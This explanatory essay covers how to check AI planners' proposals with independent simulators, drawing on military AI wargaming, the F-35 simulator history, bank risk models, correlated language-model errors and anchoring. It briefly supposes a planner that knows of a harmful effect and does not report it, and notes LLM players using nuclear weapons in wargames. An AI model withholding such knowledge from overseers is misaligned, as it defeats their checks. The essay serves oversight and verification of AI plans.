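In DASH-3, the Air Force compared AI tools with American, British and Canadian personnel on a wider range of problems, such as finding a new base for aircraft after an attack on their own or protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the courses of action from the best of them met that standard.

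Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and the people forgot or misremembered some of the details. They also worked without the classified networks and data they normally use.

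The winning tool's developers had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written instructions into a form the software could use. None of the tools was ready for real operations. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the people as a whole, and the published accounts don't include the other tools' scores. An experienced team working on familiar problems might have done far better than 48%.

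Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither it nor Henley identifies the judges, the criteria behind the two percentages, or whether the judges knew which plans came from AI. A viable plan can still lose, because the enemy gets to respond, and the published figures don't show how any of these plans fared against an opponent.

### When AI plays the game

AI could help there too, by playing the opponent. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project initially meant for the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, the software would help draft plans and run AI wargames of the alternatives. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) explains that another company, Anduril, is building Scale AI's language model into its own simulation system. Unless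 the developers keep planning and wargaming separate, the same misunderstanding could shape both a plan and the game that tests it.

The Air Force has similar ambitions. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force's head of studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that it planned to use the same AI tools for Blue and Red. Niewood also acknowledged that adversaries may think differently from Americans.

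Human organisers made that mistake in Millennium Challenge. They assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned to use couriers and signal lights, and it took detailed briefings to persuade the organisers. If one language model plays both sides, Red may be even more likely to behave as Blue expects.

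NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a three-phase test, held on 28 November 2025, of whether language models could run and play a wargame. In the first phase, the AI played a complete game alone and told a coherent story, but made critical procedural errors. In the second, it worked with people and explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. The organisers then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better. The centre published no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

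An AI that follows the rules isn't necessarily a realistic opponent. League and Dawson had AI players manage a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still found a way out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

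These results contrast with those of Kenneth Payne, who found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. Some analysts blame such behaviour on training data full of writing about deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by the game matter more. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they don't know which difference mattered. Their game gave players no fixed goals at first and let them describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

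A reviewer therefore needs to examine the opponent's instructions as closely as the rest of the simulator. In a game of the heat wave, a language model playing the neighbouring grid might share power if told to keep the region stable, but refuse if told to protect its own customers. The reviewer should try both instructions and ask someone who works at that grid which is more realistic.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 21 teams, and the models simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 8. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first of the game's two moves, but in the second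 their differences from the experts followed no clear pattern. The share of games with a decision to fire on Chinese vessels was 23 percentage points higher for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

Both models are now far out of date, but a reviewer should check newer ones for a problem the study found. A language model can play hundreds of games for less than the cost of one game with experts, but those games are useful only if the players vary as people do. When Lamparth and colleagues had the models simulate discussions within a team, the players hardly disagreed. Even describing all the players as pacifists, or as "aggressive sociopaths", did not significantly change what they did.

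## Who should build and run the simulator?

Joint Forces Command developed the concepts that Millennium Challenge was meant to test, and it also ran the exercise and reported the results. A reviewer can avoid that arrangement by keeping the simulator out of the planner's control. But somebody still has to build the simulator, pay for it and decide what to run on it, and each candidate has different weaknesses.

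### What counts as independent?

IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software. The edition from IEEE (2005) divides independence into three parts, and NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of its software handbook, applies the same three. IEEE (2025) is a newer edition.

- *Technical independence* means that the checkers did not help develop the product. They work out for themselves what problem it should solve, and they use their own tools.
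- *Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation. They choose what to test, how and when, and they can report what they find without the developer's approval.
- *Financial independence* means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget.

An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the company that sold the grid operator its planner also supplies the simulator, and the operator's engineers choose the scenarios and read the output. The check has managerial independence but not technical independence, because the same people may have built their misunderstandings into both products. If the operator instead hires a consultancy to build a separate model but pays for it from the planner project's budget, a project manager who is running late can save money by cutting the check. A 1993 National Academies report on the Space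 Shuttle's software warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks just when they should expand them.

IEEE accepts weaker arrangements for less dangerous software. For example, a developer may use its own staff as checkers. Their knowledge of the system helps, but they may share the assumptions that hid an error, and colleagues may press them to be lenient. NASA is stricter about the projects it selects for independent checks, and rules out any checker from a company associated with the developer.

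Under an exception in the IEEE standard, checkers may share the developer's simulation if a separate one would cost too much, but they must first test it for errors that could hide errors in the product.

### Four possible owners

| Owner | Expertise | Access to data | Cost | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's developer | Knows the planner, but may not know the grid | Only what the operator shares | Low if it reuses its own tools | Gains when plans pass |
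| Buyer (the grid operator) | Knows its own grid | Best | High, unless it already has a model | Suffers if a plan fails, but wants its purchase to look wise |
| Regulator | Sees many operators, but may lack specialists | Can demand data by law | One model can serve many reviews | Gets blamed for disasters more than for delays |
| Third party | Can specialise in simulation | Needs permission | Charges a fee, but can spread costs over many clients | Wants more work from whoever pays |

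The planner's developer has the clearest conflict of interest, so projects such as Thunderforge, where one company's language model is used for both planning and wargaming, need some outside check. For the heat-wave plan, the grid operator is the natural choice to build and run the simulator, because it already has a network model and the measurements to test it, and its customers would lose power if the model were wrong.

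A third party's neutrality depends largely on who hires it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. A reviewer who wants an honest outside simulation should therefore not let the planner's developer choose the firm.

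### The F-35 simulator

The F-35, a fighter aircraft made by Lockheed Martin, is an example of a buyer taking over a simulator from the maker. The Pentagon wanted pilots to fly 64 simulated missions against modern air defences that no test range could reproduce. Pilots would defend against enemy aircraft in 11 missions and cruise missiles in 22, and attack enemy aircraft, air defences and other targets in the remaining 31.

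In 2011, the office managing the F-35 programme considered a plan for the government to build the simulator, but gave the job to Lockheed Martin. Four years later, the project was in serious trouble. *F-35 JSF*, from the report for 2015 by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), attributes this to poor leadership at both the company and the programme office, which had received an extra $250 million for the work. Engineers had collected less than 10% of the flight measurements planned for validating an early version, and most of those differed significantly from the simulator's results.

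Lockheed Martin then sharply raised its price for finishing the simulator. Part of the increase covered work it should already have done. According to DOT&E, the increase prompted the programme office to move the work to a government team led by Naval Air Systems Command, which develops the Navy's aircraft. The transfer was therefore triggered by cost rather than by concern that Lockheed Martin would flatter its own aircraft. *Joint Simulation Environment* (Smith, 2018), a set of Navy slides, lists other advantages of government ownership: the reuse of government models and facilities, and connections that would let several companies add their models without exposing trade secrets.

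DOT&E objected to the new simulator, even though it would be more independent. The government team would have to discard a simulated battlefield that already worked. It would also have to reconnect the detailed models of the aircraft and enemy weapons that Lockheed Martin had built over years, and pay the company to help. DOT&E didn't believe the promised savings. It also said the move didn't address the hardest problem, getting enough flight data and adjusting the simulator to match. It predicted that the new simulator would not be ready for tests in 2018.

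That prediction was right. The programme office had expected to finish the simulator in 2017, but DOT&E's report for 2021, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, says the completion date had slipped by nearly a year every year since the transfer. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, the programme office found in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent what the aircraft could do. Three research institutions reviewed the project in 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and people.

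In late 2022, the team responsible for testing the F-35 proposed joining the group validating the simulator and taking over management of the simulator project. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, reports that the team did both. This sped up the work, but it meant that the people waiting to use the simulator were helping to decide whether it was good enough. They were still independent of Lockheed Martin, but they had a reason to want the validation finished.

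Officials accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from that year's report, counts 65 remaining deficiencies, some in the model of the aircraft, though DOT&E judged the tests would still be adequate. Pilots flew the last of the 64 missions on 21 September. By then Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 F-35s, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following March. A test that late can still reveal faults to repair, but it has little influence on the decision to buy the aircraft.

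This history mainly shows that changing owners halfway through is expensive, so a reviewer should settle who will own the simulator before anyone starts building it. It doesn't prove that the government was the wrong owner, since Lockheed Martin's version was late too and nobody knows when the company would have finished it.

### The maker's model inside the buyer's simulator

Even after the transfer, the government simulator contained Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft, called "F-35 In-A-Box". Smith notes that this was the only element whose design the government did not directly control. Using it was reasonable, because Lockheed Martin knew the aircraft best and a second model of similar detail would have been expensive. This arrangement is close to the exception in the IEEE standard.

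Flight data was the safeguard against a simulator that made the aircraft look better than it was. In its 2019 report, DOT&E warned that the simulator could mislead commanders, Congress and the officials buying the aircraft if it wasn't validated with measurements from real flights. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, helped the Navy compare the simulator with flight tests and was also one of the three organisations that reviewed the project in 2021. A reviewer who hires a specialist for both tasks should make sure the specialist doesn't assess its own work.

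The government also depended on Lockheed Martin for updates, a second problem that flight data could not solve. Licensing issues with the aircraft model contributed to delays in upgrading the simulator. Defense Daily reports a separate legal dispute over who paid for nine algorithms and therefore who holds the rights to them, though the Pentagon said the simulator did not depend on those. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in the report for 2024, records that a joint Air Force and Navy organisation took over the simulator after the 2023 trials, but the F-35 programme office kept responsibility for the aircraft model. In 2026, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one delivery of the model beyond the following year's version.

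A grid operator can face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its network model needs a description of how the gas plant's controls react when voltage falls, and the plant's maker may treat that as a trade secret. The operator has the most bargaining power before it buys the plant, so the purchase contract should include a model of the controls, later updates and the right to test the model against measurements.

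### What happens when the tested party runs the model?

Banking offers better evidence about incentives, because forecasts can eventually be checked against the outcomes of thousands of loans. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the international Basel II rules, regulators let large banks use their own approved models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, which saved it money.

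Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that moved their loans in stages from fixed rules to the banks' own models, so the same bank had some loans under each. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), they report that the models systematically underestimated defaults. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, which suggests that the people setting the prices knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated.

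In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the risk estimates of American banks that shared large loans and so were assessing the same borrower. Banks short of capital tended to give lower estimates than their partners. Honest mistakes could make any bank's estimate too low, but they wouldn't normally correlate with how much the bank stood to gain.

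Regulators oversaw the models in both cases but did not prevent the bias. A reviewer who inspects and approves a simulator supplied by the planner's developer would be relying on the same kind of protection. Bias would also be harder to detect, because two plans are rarely as similar as two banks' shares of one loan.

### Regulators that run their own models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its own simulators to check the industry's calculations. A company that wants to build a reactor must show that the reactor would stay safe if, for example, a cooling pipe broke, and it does this with its own software. The NRC's staff review the company's method and can then run a *confirmatory analysis*, a separate calculation of selected cases. They use programs such as TRACE, which simulates water and steam moving through a reactor, and MELCOR, which simulates accidents that melt the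 core.

The company still has to prove its case, so the NRC can concentrate on the accidents with the smallest safety margins instead of repeating every calculation. This is a good model for a regulator with a limited budget. One grid regulator, for example, could check a few plans from each of 20 operators. But the two calculations may be less independent than they appear. The NRC built TRACE by combining the abilities of several older programs, including RELAP5, and the reactor company NuScale developed its own program from a version of RELAP5.

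The NRC uses its simulation as a second opinion, but the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, uses its models to help set binding requirements. In its annual stress test, the Fed describes an imaginary severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose. The banks supply detailed data about their loans, but the Fed runs its own models, and since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold.

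Banks wanted to see how the Fed calculated that number. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued, arguing that the Fed should have let the public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and to invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, opposed the change because he thought it would weaken the test. In February 2026, the Fed decided to leave banks' existing stress-test capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider comments on its models before using the models to set new requirements.

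### Should the tested party see the model?

Publishing a model lets outsiders find mistakes. A consultant could spot the wrong figures in Smith and Winkler's paper only because Smith and Winkler had published them. Publishing the model is also fairer, since a bank or a planner's developer can't challenge a bad result without knowing how the reviewer reached it.

A tested party that knows the model's errors could fit its plans to them. If the Fed's model underestimated the risk of one kind of loan, a bank that knew this could make more of those loans without having to hold enough extra capital. If every bank did so, they would all be exposed to the same mistake. The Fed gave this as a reason for withholding some details when it expanded its disclosures in 2019.

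Publication can also make a model harder to change. An earlier American regulator used a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages, and set out the whole model in a public regulation. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the rule was in force, although mortgage lending was changing quickly. The test also assumed too small a fall in house prices. In September 2008, the government had to take control of both companies. A secret model can become outdated too, but a regulator can correct it without a new public rule-making process.

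The case for secrecy is stronger for an AI planner than for a bank, because a bank needs months to change its lending, whereas a planner could search for a simulator's errors overnight. The operator could still publish the simulator's equations, the pass rule and a record of how well the simulator has predicted real voltages, while keeping the random scenarios and a second simulator secret.

### Do separate builders make separate mistakes?

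That second simulator is useful only if it goes wrong in different places from the first. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked from the same description, without cooperating, to write 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

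Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made equivalent mistakes. For example, several programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

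Separate builders can fail together even without making the same mistake, because some problems are harder for everyone. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown this mathematically in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen builder's program fails on a given case, and let *p* be the average of θ over all cases. The chance that two separately built programs both fail is then

p² + variance of θ

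If two simulators are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *p*². The probability is higher if some cases are harder than others for both simulators. Suppose two grid simulators are each wrong in 1% of scenarios. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one scenario in 10,000. But if all the errors occur in the hardest tenth of scenarios, where each simulator independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, both are wrong in one scenario in 1,000. A record heat wave is likely to be among the hard cases.

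Knight and Leveson tested versions of one small program written by students, so the factor of ten in their results may not apply to professional simulators. A second version can still help, because most failures affected only one version and comparing it with the others would have revealed them. But the experiment does show that a reviewer can't multiply two small error rates and trust the tiny result.

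### When AI writes the simulator

Language models can now write much of a simulator's code, so building a second or third version takes little extra work. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their mistakes are far from independent. Comparing simulators written by models from three companies can therefore miss errors that the models share.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached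 a similar conclusion that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models acting as judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong together. Choosing between four options is also very different from writing a simulator. The guardrail experiments of 2026 are closer to a reviewer's problem, though they didn't measure shared errors directly. In them, replacing the agent's own model with one from another company did not improve the check.

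A small amount of shared risk can remove most of the benefit of building extra simulators. Suppose each of three AI-written grid simulators has a 10% chance of omitting voltage changes. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all three omit them is 0.1%. If half of each simulator's risk instead comes from a common source, such as the many textbooks and code examples that use the DC approximation, that chance is about 5%, or 50 times as high. A reviewer who saw the simulators agree because all three had omitted voltage changes would be falsely reassured.

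Two copies of one model aren't technically independent, even if they run in different companies under different managers. The reviewer can make the simulators more different by asking for different methods, not just different models. One simulator could solve the full power-flow equations while another learned from the control room's records. Engineers, rather than a language model, could write the list of effects that every simulator must include. Before comparing forecasts for the heat wave, they could also run each simulator on a past afternoon when the meters recorded low voltage. If all three show normal voltage, they have the same fault, and a fourth simulator built the same way probably will too.

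## What should a reviewer do when planner and simulator disagree?

When a planner and a simulator disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the reviewer knows to check the points where their forecasts differ. Agreement is less informative because both may have made the same mistake. The order of the work matters, since the reviewer will see a disagreement only if the two forecasts are obtained separately.

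### A working order

First, the reviewer gives the planner a form with a line for every quantity in the pass rule, and the planner enters a forecast and a range for each, at stated times. The reviewer keeps the form where the planner can't edit it. In the heat-wave example, the planner never mentioned the voltage in the southern suburbs. With the form, it would have had to give a figure, say 0.98 of normal, which the reviewer could then check.

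Engineers then run the simulation without showing the planner the results. Ideally they don't look at the planner's form either until they have finished.

Next, the reviewer compares the two sets of numbers, using a tolerance chosen beforehand. If the simulator's voltages are usually within 0.01 of the meter readings, the reviewer can ignore a gap of 0.005 but should look for an explanation when the gap is between 0.98 and 0.91.

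The reviewer questions the planner only after that, and only about the gaps. A good first question is "How did you get 0.98?", asked without revealing the simulator's figure. The planner might answer that it had assumed normal voltage everywhere, which would explain the gap. It's also worth checking a few of the matching figures against past measurements.

### Why the planner should answer first

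People who estimate a quantity tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven language models on pairs of management scenarios that differed only in such a number. All seven models' answers moved towards that number, by 16% of the length of the answer scale on average. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced it by about a tenth, but the test had only five anchoring scenarios, so that could be chance.

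A simulation result is relevant, so a planner that sees one should move towards it somewhat. The problem is that it may move too far. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told each model that another model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other answer. Suppose a model is 80% sure and hears that an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

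(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. But when the researchers hid its first answer from it, Google's Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the rule required. At that rate, 80% would fall to about 36%, and the model would switch. It even tended to switch when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, unless its own confidence was above about 77%.

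A planner that sees the simulator's estimate of "0.91" may just adopt it, and the reviewer would mistake this for agreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, while unsure models shifted toward it even when their own answers were accurate. A reviewer would want the planner to keep accurate answers and revise wrong ones.

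However, committing to an answer first can make a model less likely to change it. Gemma changed its answer in response to opposing advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when it could see that answer. Seeing the answer made it overconfident even without any advice. A planner may likewise defend a forecast mainly because it has already made it. The reviewer should therefore use the questioning to collect checkable reasons, and leave the original forecast unchanged in the record. The models in both experiments are older than today's best and were answering short questions, so the effects may be weaker in a current planner, but hiding the results takes almost no effort.

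Human checkers also influence one another. In English breast screening, two specialists read each woman's X-rays, and if they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. The extra agreements usually meant that no one else reviewed the X-rays.

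Some centres hid the first decision and others didn't, so other differences between the centres may explain part of the gap. Cooper and colleagues found that hiding it had no clear effect on the number of cancers detected. They cite a Dutch study in which a programme without a third reader detected 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it wasn't.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, though it found no harm to patients. An engineer who regards the planner as the expert might similarly accept a doubtful simulation run because it matches the planner's forecast, so the engineers shouldn't see that forecast early.

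### How much is each warning worth?

Imagine 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. Questioning the planner leads the reviewer to flag 50% of the harmful plans and 5% of the good ones, while simulation flags 80% of the harmful plans and 10% of the good ones. These rates are invented to show how the two checks combine.

If the reviewer only asks questions, 50 harmful plans and 855 good ones pass, so a plan that passes has a 5.5% chance of being harmful. With simulation alone, 20 harmful and 810 good plans pass, and the chance is 2.4%. If the reviewer uses both checks and their errors are independent, the plans divide like this:

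| Result | Harmful plans | Good plans | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check flags the plan | 10 | 769.5 | 1.3% |
| Only simulation flags it | 40 | 85.5 | 32% |
| Only questioning flags it | 10 | 40.5 | 20% |
| Both flag it | 40 | 4.5 | 90% |

A reviewer who rejected every flagged plan would stop 90 harmful plans but also about 130 good ones. Nearly all of those good plans were flagged by only one check, so reviewers should investigate disagreements before rejecting any plan.

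Assuming independence is optimistic, as it was for simulators built by different teams. If questioning misses every harmful plan that simulation misses, 20 harmful plans pass both checks, and a plan that passes both has about a 2.5% chance of causing harm. That is slightly higher than with simulation alone, because the roughly 40 plans that only questioning flags are all false alarms, and removing them leaves fewer good plans among those that pass.

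A reviewer can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by following up on plans that only one check flagged. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes this approach in 99,013 breast screenings, where the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision. Second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers would have sent home, and 82 of them (13%) had cancer, compared with 0.7% across all screenings. The warnings were well worth investigating even though most were false.

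The percentages also depend on how common harmful plans are. If only one plan in 100 were harmful, a plan flagged only by the simulator would have a 4% chance of being harmful instead of 32%.

### Finding the step where the forecasts part

Suppose the planner forecasts that no customer will lose power if North fails at 17:00, but the simulation ends at 20:00 with part of the city without power. It's more useful for the reviewer to find where the two forecasts first differ than to argue about the final result.

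Computer scientists have a quick way to find the step where two calculations first disagree. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) considers a customer who pays several servers to run a long calculation and gets different answers. The customer can identify the right answer if at least one server is honest. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains the search. The customer compares the servers' records at the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement begins in the second half; otherwise, it begins in the first. By repeatedly halving the range, the customer can find the disputed step among a million in about 20 comparisons. The customer then carries out that step and drops any server that got it wrong. *Dave* (2024), another method for settling disputed calculations, eliminates claims in the same way.

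The heat-wave plan lasts 360 minutes, so a binary search needs at most nine comparisons to find the first minute when the forecasts differ. Suppose they match until 17:09. At 17:10, the planner has the gas plant at full output and East back at 800 MW, but the simulator has the plant still starting up and East at 1,200 MW. Five minutes later in the simulation, East has used up its permitted overload time and trips. The planner and simulator disagree about a blackout because they use different start-up times for the gas plant. The planner assumed ten minutes, from the manufacturer's manual, while the engineers had entered 18 minutes, from a test on a hot day.

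The operator can settle this by starting the plant on the next warm afternoon, which uses some fuel and endangers nobody. If the start takes 17 minutes, the planner was wrong and the plan needs a faster backup. If it takes 11, the engineers should correct the simulator and rerun the whole plan, because the two may also disagree about something later in the afternoon. It might also take 14 minutes, and then both were wrong. This can't happen in the calculation, where an honest server's answer is exactly right.

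Some disagreements take many trials to settle. If the planner puts the chance that the plant won't start at 2% and the simulator uses 4%, finding out which figure is closer would take several hundred starts. It's easier to run the simulation with the worse figure and see whether the plan still passes.

The reviewer should record which one was right each time they disagree. Cases where they agree can't show which one forecasts better, because both are then right or wrong together. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses this fact to choose between two prediction models when checking the truth is expensive, as when it takes a laboratory experiment. In its setup, two helpers know the true answers, and one of them is honest. If the helpers report different answers, the researcher checks a single disputed answer and believes whichever helper got it right, so one experiment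 can be enough.

A reviewer has no helper who is sure to be honest, so they have to build a record, case by case, of whether the planner or the simulator was right. If the simulator has been right in nine of 12 disputes, it is probably the better forecaster, but if the two were equally good, it would still be right in at least nine about 7% of the time. Separate records for voltages, equipment and customers' behaviour are more useful, though they fill up more slowly. Small trials help because they also produce results for plans that the reviewer ends up rejecting.

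### When the planner knows more than the simulator's builders

This procedure works best when the simulator contains every effect that matters. A planner that understands the grid better than the simulator's builders may use effects the simulator lacks. For example, wind cools power lines, so a line can safely carry more on a breezy evening. If the simulator has one fixed limit for West, a good plan that relies on the breeze will fail in simulation.

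The same kind of gap can also let a bad plan pass. For example, a plan might have 50,000 home batteries feed the grid at 17:00, while the simulator treats them as one steady source. If the batteries' controls react to one another, the voltage could start to swing, and the simulation wouldn't show it.

In the breeze case, the two forecasts differ, the planner can explain why, and engineers can measure the line's temperature on a windy day. In the battery case, there may be no disagreement to investigate, because the planner may have missed the effect too, or may know about it and not report it, like the AI guarding the diamond.

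Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will be unable to check the most important plans of a very capable AI. The AI will consider options they never think of. Its plans will also act on a world that nobody fully understands, so reading a plan won't show whether the results will be good. If a plan achieves something people couldn't, it probably depends on something they don't know. Yudkowsky compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who couldn't work out why the air comes out cold.

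A simulator can check only some of the plans that people don't understand. If an AI outperforms people by trying more combinations of familiar actions, a simulator can calculate what an unexpected combination will do, even if nobody understands why the AI chose it. But if the AI outperforms them by using a mechanism they don't know about, the simulator won't include that mechanism and may mispredict plans that rely on it.

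Yudkowsky was discussing plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everybody. Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every field of research it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, identifies this belief as the main difference between his views and Christiano's, and doubts that checking is generally easy.

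It is often easy to check that a plan brings its promised benefit, and much harder to rule out side effects that are slow or far away. A thirteenth-century buyer who could switch on an air conditioner would feel the cold air at once, without understanding the design. But chemists realised only in the 1970s that gases used in many air conditioners could damage the ozone layer.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the individual views of eight team members. They largely agreed that people can't foresee all of a powerful AI's options, but disagreed about whether a plan could be both checkable and powerful enough. One strongly agreed that people can't judge a plan just by reading it, especially when its consequences are hard to observe or trace to a cause. Another suggested judging the AI's reasoning instead. A reviewer can do some of this by asking which mechanism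 each step relies on. But sound reasoning about the batteries' total output wouldn't reveal that their controls interact.

### Restricting, staging and reversing

The reviewer could allow only plans that use mechanisms the simulator contains. The DeepMind researchers list limited domains among the approaches worth investigating. For the grid, the reviewer could write a list of permitted actions, such as opening breakers and starting power stations, within ranges where engineers have already compared the simulator with measurements. Plans could not use the batteries until somebody had modelled their controls. A rule against *relying* on unknown effects would be too weak, because a plan can trigger one by accident.

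The restriction also rules out some good plans, including the one that uses the breeze. Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "safe-but-useless" trade-off and argues that a restricted AI won't stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous one. Some of the DeepMind researchers disagreed, and one suggested that narrow systems could help people cooperate. A grid operator has a more modest aim, and a planner limited to well-understood switching can still get a city through a heat wave.

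If a plan has to go beyond the simulator, the reviewer can have people carry it out in stages. The operator might try 50 batteries, then 500, then 5,000. Before each stage, the planner and the simulator both forecast the voltage, and the operator stops if the measurement falls outside either range. Suppose that a first stage would expose four in five harmful plans and never stop a good one. A plan that only simulation had flagged starts with a 32% chance of being harmful. After a clean first stage, the chance is

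(0.32 × 0.2) / (0.32 × 0.2 + 0.68) ≈ 0.09

If only questioning had flagged the plan, the chance would fall from 20% to about 5%.

Staging works only if the trouble appears while the plan is still small. The batteries might work well until 20,000 of them run together, so the operator should take smaller steps once the trial goes beyond anything tried before. Other harms take years to appear. A planner with harmful goals could also write a plan whose early stages are safe.

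Yudkowsky's most serious objection is that some failures leave nobody able to try again. Christiano accepts that there will be a first attempt that has to succeed, but argues that people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He also expects the first very powerful AI systems to do large projects by combining smaller tasks that have quick feedback, which would give many projects natural points to stop and measure. Neither argument helps with a plan whose first real step could be catastrophic. If the reviewer can't simulate that step reliably, the safe answer is to refuse the plan.

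When two plans have similar forecasts, the reviewer should prefer the one that is easier to undo. An operator can usually reclose a breaker within minutes, but replacing a burned-out line may take weeks. Irreversible steps should come last where possible, after the measurements from earlier steps have arrived. The operator also has to be able to undo a step faster than the damage spreads. A ten-minute procedure for reconnecting West won't stop a cascade that takes seconds. The claim that a step can be reversed is also a forecast, so the operator should test the reversal before relying on it.

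How much weight each check deserves depends on what the plan acts on, and so does the best way to settle a disagreement.

| The plan acts on | Stronger check | What the other check adds | How to settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | Simulation, if engineers have compared the model with measurements in similar conditions | Asking can bring up crews, deliveries and rules that the model leaves out | Try the disputed step when demand is low |
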